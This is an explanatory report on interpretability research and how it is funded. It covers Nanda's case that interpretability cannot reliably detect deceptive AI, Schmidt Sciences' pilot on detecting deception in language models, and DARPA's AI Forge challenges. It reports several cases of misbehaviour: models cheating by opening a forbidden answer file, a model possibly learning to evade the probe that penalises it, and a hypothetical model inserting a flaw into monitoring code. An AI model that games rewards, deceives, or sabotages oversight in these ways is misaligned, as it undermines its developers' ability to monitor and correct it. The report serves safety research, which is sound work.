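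The essay's argument is weakest where it uses this record to draw a conclusion about funding. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" but don't estimate what other safety research has achieved with similar sums. Without that comparison, a funder can't tell whether moving the money would do any good.

They favour representation engineering, which also uses a model's internals. Researchers look for patterns of activity spread across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken them, for instance to make a model more honest. Hendrycks has worked on this technique, so he has a stake in the argument. Following their advice would move some of the money from one white-box approach to another.

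### Why interpretability may not find a deceptive model

Nanda makes a more specific objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which responds to the kind of argument that Amodei had just made for interpretability as a safeguard. According to that argument, developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one can imitate good behaviour perfectly, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda used to believe this, but he now thinks it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

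One reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can find evidence that a model contains a mechanism for deception, but to certify the model as honest they would have to show that it contains no such mechanism. Amodei expects a model to contain more than a million circuits. Even if it had only a million, researchers who understood 99.9% of them would have 1,000 left, and any of those could be involved in deception.

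A reader commenting under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested running only the 99.9% of a model that researchers understand and discarding the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. A partial model built from those explanations would probably be useless, so the idea depends on much better methods than now exist.

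Nanda suggests that "high reliability" might mean, for example, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either white-box or black-box methods will provide that assurance about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems might do a lot of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives.

For powerful systems short of superintelligence, he would probably try reading the model's written reasoning first. Developers could also edit that reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't in a test, or question many copies of the model separately and compare their answers. These methods also have weaknesses. One commenter pointed out that AI companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, while researchers don't do this with the models they build for experiments. A model's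 words may therefore be a less reliable guide in real products than in the laboratory, and its internals may be comparatively more reliable.

Despite this, Nanda does not recommend cutting the research. He thinks interpretability "remains worth investing in" because it can catch some things that other methods miss, which is also the reason to combine several lie detectors. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised him as believing that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". But Nanda warned listeners against concluding that investment should fall sharply, and he praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

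### Failure and funding are separate questions

A method can be worth funding even if it fails at its original purpose. Sparse autoencoders may never give a complete list of a model's concepts, but they helped the DeepMind team find a mistake in its data. Linear probes were almost perfect at DeepMind's task, but they are so cheap to train that a large grant for more of them might add very little. A funder who wants better probes might do more good by paying for realistic examples of deception to train and test them on.

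The evidence so far mostly concerns the methods. DeepMind's result supports moving effort away from one technique, and Nanda's argument is a reason not to expect certainty from any method. To decide on a budget, a funder has to estimate what the next million dollars would achieve in interpretability and elsewhere. Comparisons with cheap black-box methods on realistic tasks would help, but few researchers had made them before 2025.

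### The turn to narrower goals

At the end of 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of near-complete understanding. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for research that the team can check against objective tasks on current models. In one of his examples, Anthropic researchers wanted to change how a Claude Sonnet model behaved when it recognised a test, and simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

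The Google DeepMind team hoped instead to investigate individual incidents. Suppose a model writes a security flaw into the code of a monitoring system. Its developer has a grave problem if this was deliberate, but an ordinary bug if the model was confused. Researchers can gather evidence for and against each explanation without having to prove that the model contains no deception at all, which is difficult.

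The team also wants to use probes as monitors. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses values the model has already computed, so a developer can run it on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a slower check that needs more compute. Even a fairly inaccurate probe might be useful in this role, provided it rarely misses serious cases.

Another project concerns models that reason at length in text. To test whether a sentence in that reasoning matters, researchers can have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of correct final answers rises from 40% to 80%, the sentence was important, and researchers can then study the computation behind it. Generating the continuations doesn't require access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind considers reasoning models badly neglected, because most mechanistic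 methods deal with the computation behind a single word.

Critics can test the new approach, but its aims are more modest. A better way to investigate single incidents is a weaker reason for a very large programme than Amodei's "MRI for AI". The DeepMind team accepts that its methods will face strong competition. The baseline for using a model's internals to improve training is "just get better data", which a developer can do with its existing tools.

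Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported a result of this kind on 5 November 2026, and Booth described the work for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire's researchers gave models a series of maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the models learned to look in the file almost every time. The researchers then changed the reward to also penalise a model when a probe detected cheating. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating.

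If the finding holds up, it shows that researchers can use knowledge of a model's internals to change what the model learns, as well as to detect faults afterwards. However, Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most capable ones, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Training against a probe may also teach a model to cheat in ways the probe misses. Google DeepMind had warned a year earlier that enough training pressure breaks every intervention of this kind.

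The puzzle experiment also has an obvious black-box alternative: a developer can log which files a model opens and penalise it for opening the forbidden one. The probe would be more valuable when cheating leaves no such trace, for example when a model recognises the question from its training data and invents a derivation to fit the remembered answer.

### Schmidt Sciences' conditional bet

In its early 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences treated the dispute as something that research can settle. Applicants could request $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, and a one-year project could request the full million. Schmidt Sciences called the scheme a pilot and wrote that signs of meaningful progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment in this space". It did not say how large that investment would be or how much progress it would require, so the statement indicates intent but does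 not commit Schmidt Sciences to further funding.

An invented example shows why a sceptical funder might still pay for a pilot. Suppose a full programme would cost $50 million and produce benefits that the funder values at $150 million, but only if the methods work, which has a one-in-five chance. Funding the programme straight away has an expected value of

0.2 × 150 − 50 = −$20 million.

Now suppose that an $8 million pilot would show for certain whether the methods work. The funder then pays for the full programme only in the good case:

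0.2 × (150 − 50) − 8 = +$12 million.

The pilot is worth running even though the methods will probably fail, but its value depends on how well the test rejects methods that don't work. If 30% of those methods pass anyway, the funder can expect to lose another 0.8 × 0.3 × $50 million = $12 million on them, which cancels the whole gain.

Schmidt Sciences set a demanding standard on paper. It wanted tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the model's parameters, to show that understanding the model's internals is useful. The tools also had to work in realistic use, beyond the usual academic benchmarks. The call applied this test to only one problem, deceptive behaviour in language models, which made projects easier to compare than in a general interpretability call.

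The definition of deceptive behaviour is broad. It covers stating something the model represents as false, but also leaving out relevant information, claiming too much confidence, flattering a user at the expense of the truth and tampering with evidence. Schmidt Sciences invited work in three directions:

- Detection: finding contradictions between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action.
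- Steering: changing a model's internal values or parameters to make it more truthful, without side effects.
- Applications: using these methods for some practical purpose, such as showing users how truthful an answer is or improving the decisions of a team of people and AI systems.

Steering projects should produce methods that beat both prompting and ordinary further training. The methods should also work on text the model itself produces in realistic situations, since a method can succeed on examples that researchers wrote and fail on the model's own deceptions. Schmidt Sciences welcomed negative results on steering, including studies showing that black-box training consistently does better. This is sensible for a pilot, because the funder would have trouble learning whether to stop if researchers could publish only successes.

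The restrictions rule out much of what Olah had asked for in 2021, and they exclude research that aims only to understand a network. Projects to improve sparse autoencoders are out of scope unless they measure the effect on detecting or steering deception. General-purpose auditing techniques and attempts to forecast how a model will behave in new situations are also out of scope unless they explicitly assess an effect on deceptive behaviour.

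Schmidt Sciences had considered a stricter test. Its undated programme page, *AI Interpretability*, describes a competition between "red teams" and "blue teams" over deceptive models. The blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. This prevents them from training a probe on the exact fault they will be tested on, which can happen when the same researchers design both the detector and its test.

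### A detector that passes and one that fails

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and the model sometimes leaves out an exclusion that would put a customer off buying a policy. Researchers collect 10,000 conversations and find 200 with such an omission. To rule out cases where the model lacks the information, they ask it separately and neutrally whether the policy covers the case, and keep only the conversations for which it answers that question correctly.

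The black-box baseline is a second language model that reads each conversation and the policy document, then flags suspicious answers. The researchers set every detector to falsely flag 98 of the 9,800 honest conversations (1%), because otherwise a detector could catch more deception by flagging more conversations.

| Detector | Deceptive conversations caught, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 9,800 |
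|---|---|---|
| Second language model (baseline) | 120 | 98 |
| Probe trained on lists of true and false statements | 90 | 98 |
| Probe trained on varied conversations from other businesses | 150 | 98 |

The probe trained on lists of statements fails on the insurance conversations because it catches fewer of the 200 than the baseline does, although it does far better than random flagging, which would catch about two. One reason could be that each of the model's sentences is true and the deception lies in what it omits. The probe might still have scored 99% on further lists of statements, and a paper that reported only that number would make it look excellent.

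The probe trained on conversations catches 30 more than the baseline and passes this part of the test. The researchers should try it in another setting, such as loans, before they claim that it generalises. They should also check that it isn't just detecting difficult questions about exclusions. The number of cases matters too, because if they had found only 20 deceptive conversations, a result of 15 against 12 could easily be luck.

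A probe that performs worse than the baseline may still be useful if it catches different cases. Suppose another probe finds only 80 deceptive conversations, but the baseline missed 50 of them. Together they catch 170, compared with 120 for the baseline alone, with up to 196 false alarms. Because the pair raises more false alarms, the researchers should loosen the baseline's threshold until it also raises 196, then compare the two. If the baseline then catches 140, the probe has added 30 cases. The probe could also be more efficient, and Schmidt Sciences listed the trade-off between performance and efficiency among the subjects it would fund.

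The hardest part of the test is establishing what the model "knows". A model that answers correctly when asked directly may still have failed to recall the exclusion during the sales conversation, which would be a mistake rather than deception. The call defines deception by what the model internally represents, but researchers have no independent way to measure that. Google DeepMind also reported significant conceptual problems with simple approaches to detecting deception. Disputes over which responses to label deceptive could leave a pilot without a clear result even if the detectors work.

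### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

Schmidt Sciences ran a second and broader call at almost the same time, with larger grants.

| | AI Interpretability pilot | Science of Trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | $300,000 to $1 million | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more |
| Length | One to three years | One to three years |
| Deadline | 26 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 |
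| Subject | Deceptive behaviour in language models | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier models |

Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grant size and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. Its warnings to applicants resemble the pilot's demands. The common reasons for rejection it listed included a benchmark with no evidence that it measures the right thing, a vague plan without experiments or baselines, and a failure to explain what researchers would learn if the project didn't work.

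Interpretability features in all three of the call's aims, most prominently in the one on characterising and forecasting misalignment. In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks when models behave as if they had internal representations of beliefs and goals, and how training produces them. It also asks whether researchers can detect a "proxy" objective inside a model. For example, a developer may want a model to be helpful but reward it when users approve of its answers. The model could learn to seek approval, which looks the same as helpfulness until a user wants to hear something false. Finding that difference in the model's internals before it shows up in use would be an advance on black-box testing.

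Under the aim on measurements and interventions, Schmidt Sciences asks when changing features or circuits has advantages over ordinary training on behaviour. The wording allows that it may never have any. Under the remaining aim, on overseeing systems with superhuman abilities, Schmidt Sciences asks how to get a model to report its internal information honestly. Most of the other questions under that aim concern topics such as weaker models supervising stronger ones or AI agents colluding.

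This broader call could therefore fund some of the basic research that the pilot excludes, with grants that could reach five times the pilot's maximum or more. But interpretability teams would have to compete with specialists in evaluation, oversight and multi-agent systems, and no share of the money is reserved for interpretability.

Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to both calls in summer 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's scientists, gives the same timing for the interpretability pilot. A brief web and news search found no awards from either call, but Schmidt Sciences may well have made some, since recipients can be slow to announce them. In April 2026, for example, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) announced a grant from the 2025 Trustworthy AI round. Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received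 $300,000 to study when, why and how language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already prefers. The project aims to make the models' reasoning more accurate, transparent and fair, and to align it with safety objectives.

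## The US AI Action Plan and AI Forge, July 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* a week before Britain opened the Alignment Project. The plan is mostly about deregulation, data centres and exports, but one of the 15 items under its first heading is to invest in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, and robustness means that the system keeps working when someone attacks it. The item led to AI Forge, a programme that offers American universities money for one-year projects.

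### What the Action Plan proposed

The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, states that engineers know in general how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, so the military can't easily use it where lives are at stake.

Predicting how a system will behave doesn't always require knowing how it works. Doctors can predict the effects of some drugs well without knowing how they work, because trials have measured those effects, and developers can measure a model's failure rate in the same way. But test results only predict behavior well in conditions similar to those tested. Opponents in a war try to create conditions that nobody tested, so the military has a better reason than most users to want to know how a model works.

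Amodei had wanted interpretability mainly to catch models that deceive their developers. The Action Plan's item presents the research as a way to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security, and doesn't mention deception. A funder with that aim will value a tool that helps an officer judge when to rely on a system, even if the tool can't detect deception.

The administration recommended three actions:

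- DARPA should launch a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models and helps to write standards.
- The next national strategic plan for AI research, which the White House science office was to write, should make fundamental advances in these fields a priority.
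- The defence, energy and homeland security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control of their use and security flaws.

The second of these resembles the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, a month earlier, to use the national research plan. The think tanks had also suggested prizes and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing, but the item includes neither.

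The administration also noted in the plan that academic research often relies on having a model's parameters and training data, and it promised a "supportive environment" for developers who publish them. It left the decision to publish entirely to the developer. More open models would help white-box researchers, but nothing in the plan would give them access to the internals of closed models.

The action plan directs agencies but appropriates no money, which only Congress can do. AEI, a Washington think tank, found that roughly a third of the plan's recommended actions had no designated lead agency. It also found no timelines and could not tell whether any new funding would follow. In the interpretability item, DARPA clearly leads the technology programme, but the hackathon involves five government bodies and none is in charge.

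### Reactions and the agencies' budgets

Policy organisations mostly liked the item. LawAI expected each of the three actions to be useful for securing frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, describing a call for "major investment" at the heart of the plan. The item's heading begins with "invest", but the administration named no sum, so the investment may not be major.

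In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers argued that the national security agencies can't just use whatever AI companies make, and have to signal that they want interpretable, controllable and robust systems. Such a signal could matter more than grants if companies responded by paying for the research themselves. But a research programme is a weaker signal of demand than a purchasing rule would be.

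Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the DARPA programme and hoped it would also study subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents interact.

Reviewers were more worried about who would carry out the plan. Jenny Marron, also at IAPS, pointed out that budgets and staff had been shrinking across the government even though AI was supposedly a priority, so agencies would have to give something up to act on the plan. The Federation of American Scientists thought the deep cuts fit poorly with the administration's ambitions and put pressure on Congress to support those ambitions. In the CNAS comments, Ruby Scanlon wrote that funding levels would be what to watch in the plan's neighbouring item on basic AI research. None of them gave figures for DARPA, NSF or CAISI, so their comments support a general worry but not an estimate of what interpretability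 lost.

CAISI was the most exposed of the three agencies because no act of Congress had established it, which made it easier for an administration to close or reshape. The plan mentions it 17 times, according to IAPS, but CAISI's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks before the plan's release. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

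The agencies' budgets for fiscal year 2027 were still unsettled that autumn. After the delays at the NIH, even an agreed budget would not have guaranteed that laboratories received the money.

### From the plan to a forum of universities

DARPA, NSF and CAISI took about ten months to turn the recommendation into a public programme. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. *AI Forge*, DARPA's June research agenda, sets out the research problems the group agreed on. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan.

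DARPA did not name the eight companies, and its list of attendees does not mention university researchers, who were to do the work. The consensus was therefore between the people who sell AI systems and the people who buy them. They have valuable knowledge of what goes wrong in use, but are less likely to know which problems a laboratory can make progress on in a year.

DARPA justifies the public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is convincing for models that process military sensor data. It is less convincing for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because a company selling agents to banks also needs to know why an agent behaved strangely.

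The agencies opened the programme to universities on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months, and NSF published a matching notice. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, argued that some risky work needs both companies, which have the huge models and the computing power, and universities, which do deep research and train people.

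On the same day, DARPA published a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), with responses due by 22 June. Each university could send only one response, of up to eight pages, which a senior official such as the provost had to authorise, and DARPA would not cover the cost of responding. It asked each university to describe its past research, computing facilities and defence partnerships, and to rank the three thrusts by interest.

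It also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract containing government terms within 30 days of selection, and if not, what had caused the delay. University lawyers can easily take longer over a contract than DARPA wanted to allow, which is a problem for a project that lasts only a year.

Nearly 130 universities responded, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". But a response took only a few pages and put the university on a list of institutions that might later get funding, so the number is better evidence that universities want research money than that they want this programme. DARPA's summary of the responses omitted the rankings, which would have shown how many universities put interpretability first.

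Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the resulting forum, and the company GovSignals runs its website. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 universities and 13 government bodies as participants, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. It listed no companies, although one of the forum's main purposes is exchange between universities and frontier companies. Also missing were Stanford and Princeton, which each had a recipient in the interpretability group of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

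### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people. Its goal is "operational interpretability", which means methods that suit particular users, work at scale, and help those users anticipate failures and judge how certain a model is. DARPA's Explainable AI programme also focused on users, but the new agenda covers both models' internal mechanisms and the behaviour of systems nobody can look inside.

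In the challenge closest to what Olah had asked for, DARPA criticizes many current methods for showing only that some feature "mattered", when an operator needs to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs, and researchers find a feature for camouflage netting that is active in 950 of 1,000 photographs the model labels "military vehicle". When they suppress the feature and run the same photographs again, only 30 labels change. The feature goes along with the decision but rarely causes it, perhaps because the model mainly relies on the shape of the wheels. If so, researchers can predict that the model will miss military vehicles on tracks, and they can test that prediction. DARPA wants methods that support this sort of prediction in serious use. It adds that researchers could apply the same tools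 to models trained on scientific data and perhaps extract concepts that scientists don't yet have.

### Tracing a failure without looking inside

Another challenge bars teams from accessing the internals. DARPA argues that some of the worst failures emerge only after a long series of interactions, and that the cause may be a gradual drift or a small event much earlier. Teams have to find the cause and support their conclusion with evidence that others can test.

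Consider an invented agent that plans deliveries over 512 steps and ends up sending fuel to the wrong depot. If investigators can restore the situation as it was after any given step, they can let the agent continue from there and see how often it fails. Agents vary from run to run, so they might do this 20 times from each point. Trying every step would take

512 × 20 = 10,240 runs.

A search that halves the range each time is much cheaper. The investigators start from step 256. If the agent now fails as rarely as it does from the beginning, the damage happened later, and if it usually fails, the damage had already happened. They then test the middle of the half that remains. Nine rounds narrow 512 steps down to one, because 2⁹ = 512, so the search takes

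9 × 20 = 180 runs.

This search works if a single step caused the failure. If the agent drifted a little at every step, the failure rate rises slowly and the search picks out a step with no particular significance. If two individually harmless events combined to cause the failure, the search finds only the later one. The investigators also need a complete record of what the agent saw and a way to recreate it, which a real delivery network won't provide. DARPA therefore asks for tools that monitor a system continuously and keep verifiable records, as well as methods for analysing them.

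### Automatic explanations, agents and AI-made science

DARPA also wants systems that explain models automatically. Experts now study models case by case and can't keep up as models grow and spread to more uses. The systems would have to produce different explanations for different users, from text, images, audio and other sensor data, and keep improving as models change. DARPA recognizes the danger that a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what the model being explained did, and that people will trust it too much.

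One way to test an explanation of a model is to check whether it helps a second model predict the first one's answers to new questions. Researchers could compare the second model's predictions with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve them, it probably contains little information about the first model. An explanation can improve predictions and still be wrong about the mechanism, but the test would identify many uninformative explanations.

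For agents, DARPA wants tools that help explain why a system took a certain series of actions, rather than why a model produced a certain word. When a monitor detects odd behaviour, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about its origin. Suppose an agent deletes a log file it should have kept. It may have followed a note it wrote in its own memory three days earlier, acted on a faulty message from another program, or learned the habit in training that rewarded tidy folders. To test the first two hypotheses, researchers can remove the note or correct the message and run the agent again. To test the third, they would compare the model with a version saved before that stage of training, which only the developer is likely to have. DARPA also suggests collecting behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures so that investigators can recognise causes they have seen before. This is close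 to the work on single incidents that Google DeepMind's team had turned to at the end of 2025.

The remaining challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, especially when their knowledge exceeds that of the people checking them. A benchmark with fixed answers is of little use for judging a new materials science hypothesis that may take years to confirm. DARPA wants ways to combine expert opinions with automated judges, tests of those judges' reliability, and "evidence packages" that let other scientists trace how a result came about.

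This is a real problem, but it has little to do with understanding a model. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it. The challenge also includes assessing a system's explanations and causal accounts, which is somewhat closer to interpretability, but they are evaluated as scientific work.

| Challenge, June 2026 | Access to the model's internals | Understanding the system is a main aim |
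|---|---|---|
| Causes of a model's decisions | Necessary | Yes |
| Failures after a long series of steps | Excluded | Yes |
| Automated explanations | Optional | Yes |
| Agents' chains of actions | Optional | Yes |
| Evaluating AI-made science | Unnecessary | No |

Four of the five challenges count as interpretability under the counting rule, which allows black-box methods, but only the challenge on causes requires looking inside a model. A reader who takes "interpretability" to mean reverse-engineering would therefore greatly overestimate the programme's contribution. The breadth may be sensible, because an officer whose system has failed doesn't care whether the explanation came from studying the model's internals or its behaviour, and many of the systems the government buys will be closed.

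Unlike the Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences calls, the challenges do not require a white-box method to beat a simpler one on the same task. DARPA asks for rigorous benchmarks relevant to military missions, and a careful team would include this comparison in its benchmarks. But a team could also report that its tool finds the cause of 60% of failures without checking how many an engineer finds by reading the logs.

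### The second cycle

DARPA and its partners revised the challenges in the autumn. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance. Two of the nine, predicting emerging failures and establishing "causal accountability", are about interpretability. The guiding question for both is whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it.

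The evaluation of AI-made science has moved to assurance, which has two challenges. One is to verify the scientific results of systems that exceed human expertise, and the other is to keep justifying trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. Interpretability no longer has separate challenges for automated explanations and agents, though teams could work on both under the new headings.

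Interpretability's share of the programme's challenges fell from a third (5 of 15) to 22% (2 of 9). If the challenge on science, which was never a good fit, is not counted as interpretability, the earlier share was 27% (4 of 15). These shares are a poor guide to how money is divided, because the Governing Council, which chooses the projects, can fund three teams under one challenge and none under another.

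The thrust is now more coherent but not necessarily more mechanistic. A team could meet the challenge on predicting failures with either a probe or a statistical model that tracks how often an agent repeats itself, though the counting rule would generally exclude both because they are alarms. The challenge on causal accountability combines two of the original five challenges, one on causes inside a model and one on tracing failures from outside it, so teams using black-box methods can also compete for it.

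The agenda is updated every six months but projects last twelve, so it will change at least once during each project. After this revision, for example, a university that won a first-cycle project on evaluating AI-made science will present its results under an interpretability thrust that no longer includes that subject.

### How a university wins a project

Riverside Research sends each call to the forum's members, who email back a short application. The rest of the process, as GovSignals describes it, has more rounds than paperwork:

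1. Riverside Research passes the applications to the Governing Council.
2. The council picks some of the teams to present their idea at a "Pitch Day", in person or by video.
3. It then makes a final selection.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months.
6. It demonstrates its results to the council.

The main document is an abstract of at most five pages. Applicants also submit a letter of endorsement from the university, CVs, an estimate of the resources they need and a disclosure of any existing intellectual property. This is less paperwork than the full proposals NSF required for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Teams pay for their own travel to Pitch Day.

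A university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits several, reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. Even if every listed university applied, the council would have only 129 abstracts to read, an average of between eight and nine for each of the original 15 challenges. The Alignment Project had more than 800 to sort through.

The rule puts interpretability groups at large universities at a disadvantage. A university with good groups in interpretability, control and computer security has to choose among them before the council sees anything, and administrators may prefer whoever has worked with the military before. Researchers can partly get around this by joining abstracts led by other universities, which they may do any number of times. The rule doesn't hurt a small college with one strong group, which gets the same single chance as MIT.

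### What a year and $1.5 million allow

In June, DARPA told universities to expect projects of "$750K to $3M or higher". The first cycle's cap, which included salaries and overhead, was $1.5 million, half the upper figure. The two may not be quite comparable, because compute came on top of the cap and DARPA had not said whether its June range included compute.

At the cost of an MIT postdoc on a federal grant, and ignoring equipment and travel, the cap would pay for

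1,500,000 ÷ 151,000 ≈ 9.9 researcher-years.

Since a project lasts one year, that means ten people working at once, a large group for a university to put together. If hiring each of them took four to six months, a third to a half of the project would be over before they started. According to GovSignals, teams should also be largely final by the award, and later changes need approval. So the money mainly suits laboratories that already have the people and can move them from other work. For those laboratories, a cap of $3 million would hardly have changed what they could do in twelve months.

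The one-year length matters more than the cap. NDIF, by comparison, has four years of funding. A year is enough to build a benchmark or test whether an existing method works on agents, but not to establish what DARPA calls a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". DeepMind researchers needed months to partly explain a single ability of Chinchilla, even with their company's own model and computers. Doctoral students take several years to finish a degree and would need other funding for most of that time. Universities can apply again in later cycles, which GovSignals expects about every six months, but renewal is not guaranteed.

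There is still a good argument for short projects. The field's standard tool of 2024 was in doubt by 2025, so a four-year grant can commit a team to a method its members no longer believe in. A funder that pays for one year and decides whether to continue after seeing a demonstration loses less money on a bad idea, and this approach works if the funder keeps paying for the good ones.

### Compute and access to models

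Compute support is the most useful of the terms for interpretability research. Applicants estimate the processing power or model credits they need and leave the cost out of their budget, so they don't have to choose between hiring a postdoc and buying computing time. GovSignals gives no fixed limit per project but asks for a realistic, justified estimate.

In the first cycle this support came through the cloud, and it is unclear how much access it gave to models' internals. DARPA had promised universities "access to frontier-scale compute and models". But credits for a commercial model normally buy only its outputs, which would be enough for the challenge on long failures but useless for the one on internal causes. Unless a company agrees to more, teams working on causes will study models whose files are public, as they could before. The forum lets universities ask for more in front of officials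 who buy from the companies, which may help them more than anything in the written terms.

DARPA tells companies that by joining they can gain credibility in national security, influence how the government will verify AI systems, and draw on university talent for problems they don't yet compete on. Companies can also use the results. Project teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, including in a closed commercial product. DARPA had told universities not to respond if they could not accept a shared arrangement.

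Open licensing helps interpretability more than most fields, because researchers can only compare methods if they can run them. It also goes further than the Alignment Project, which did not guarantee that grantees could publish. But it lets foreign militaries download tools from a programme justified by military needs. DARPA seems to accept this, since it classifies the projects as fundamental research and wants companies across the American market to adopt the results.

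### Who may lead and who may take part

Only American universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres can't participate even as partners. A company may join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, but it can't lead one, and independent researchers can't apply alone. Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls were open to all of these applicants.

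Each project has one principal investigator, who must spend at least 20% of their time on it, and may have several co-investigators. All of these investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. In June, DARPA had expected to apply the same requirement to other key researchers. The rules on the forum's site are looser. GovSignals confirms that someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, can be a technical lead. Students and postdocs from abroad can also take part.

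Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still submit two identity documents and two forms, one of which explains why the project needs them. The team can name foreign participants in the abstract immediately but needs approval for them before the pitch phase. Because the process is so fast, a professor choosing between two equally good postdocs has a reason to pick the one who needs no approval.

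Although the government has an ordinary security interest in knowing who works on tools for its military systems, the restriction on project leaders fits poorly with the other terms. The research is unclassified and the results will be public, so barring foreign professors from leading projects protects few secrets. It also reduces the number of people who can lead projects in an already small field.

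The terms suit a team of American academics that already works on agents or model failures, has staff free, and wants to try its methods on problems that someone needs solved. They are a very poor fit for a foreign-born theorist with a five-year plan to reverse-engineer a network. This specialisation is defensible because charities will fund the theorist, and few charities could bring 13 government bodies to a demonstration. It would be less defensible if AI Forge became the main source of American public money for interpretability.

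### Money and results by November 2026

The only published total for AI Forge is $40 million. It comes from a release by the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release gives the figure in brackets after AI Forge in a list of areas where the department and NSF intend to work together. It does not specify which agency will pay, over how many years, or whether the sum includes compute and administration. The $40 million is announced funding, and the planned cooperation depends on each agency's available resources.

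If the whole $40 million went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would pay for 26 of them. Administration, and perhaps computing, will reduce that number, while projects that cost less than the cap will raise it. Interpretability's share would be

$40 million × 5/15 ≈ $13.3 million

if every challenge of June 2026 received the same amount, and

$40 million × 2/9 ≈ $8.9 million

on the second cycle's list. Nothing obliges the council to divide the money evenly, so these figures only indicate the scale. They are of the same order as the $7.6 million to $13.3 million that an even division of Open Philanthropy's $40 million call would have given its areas on model transparency. The same release commits $200 million to a network of automated laboratories, five times the figure for all of AI Forge.

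Universities answered the request for information by 22 June, and by 27 August GovSignals' *AI Forge* reported that the first cycle had closed. The forum's site listed no active projects or published outcomes at that time, which is unsurprising so soon after a deadline. A search in late November still found no list of winners. The council may have chosen winners without announcing them, or Riverside Research may still have been negotiating subcontracts. A team that started in December 2026 would demonstrate its results at the end of 2027.

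The second cycle's challenges have been set, but it has no public timetable. The site announced that the next schedule would appear on 23 October, but GovSignals still carried the same announcement on 25 November. Members may have received the dates through the forum's private portal, where the organisers had said in August that they would publish them.

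## Is money or talent the binding constraint?

How much research a funding call produces depends on what research groups are short of. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise a group's output most. If a laboratory already has more money than its senior staff can use, a bigger grant will change very little. Most of the evidence covers AI safety as a whole, so it applies to interpretability only roughly.

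### A budget for 40 people and supervisors for 24

Suppose an interpretability institute has $10 million a year for researchers, who cost $250,000 each. The money would pay for 40 of them. But the institute has only six supervisors, whose own pay comes from another budget, and each can guide four people. The number of researchers at work is therefore

the smaller of 10,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 40 and 6 × 4 = 24.

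The 24 researchers cost $6 million, and the other $4 million is unspent. Another $1 million would raise the unspent sum to $5 million without adding any researchers.

| Yearly budget | Supervisors | Researchers the money pays for | Researchers the supervisors can guide | Researchers at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| $11 million | 6 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
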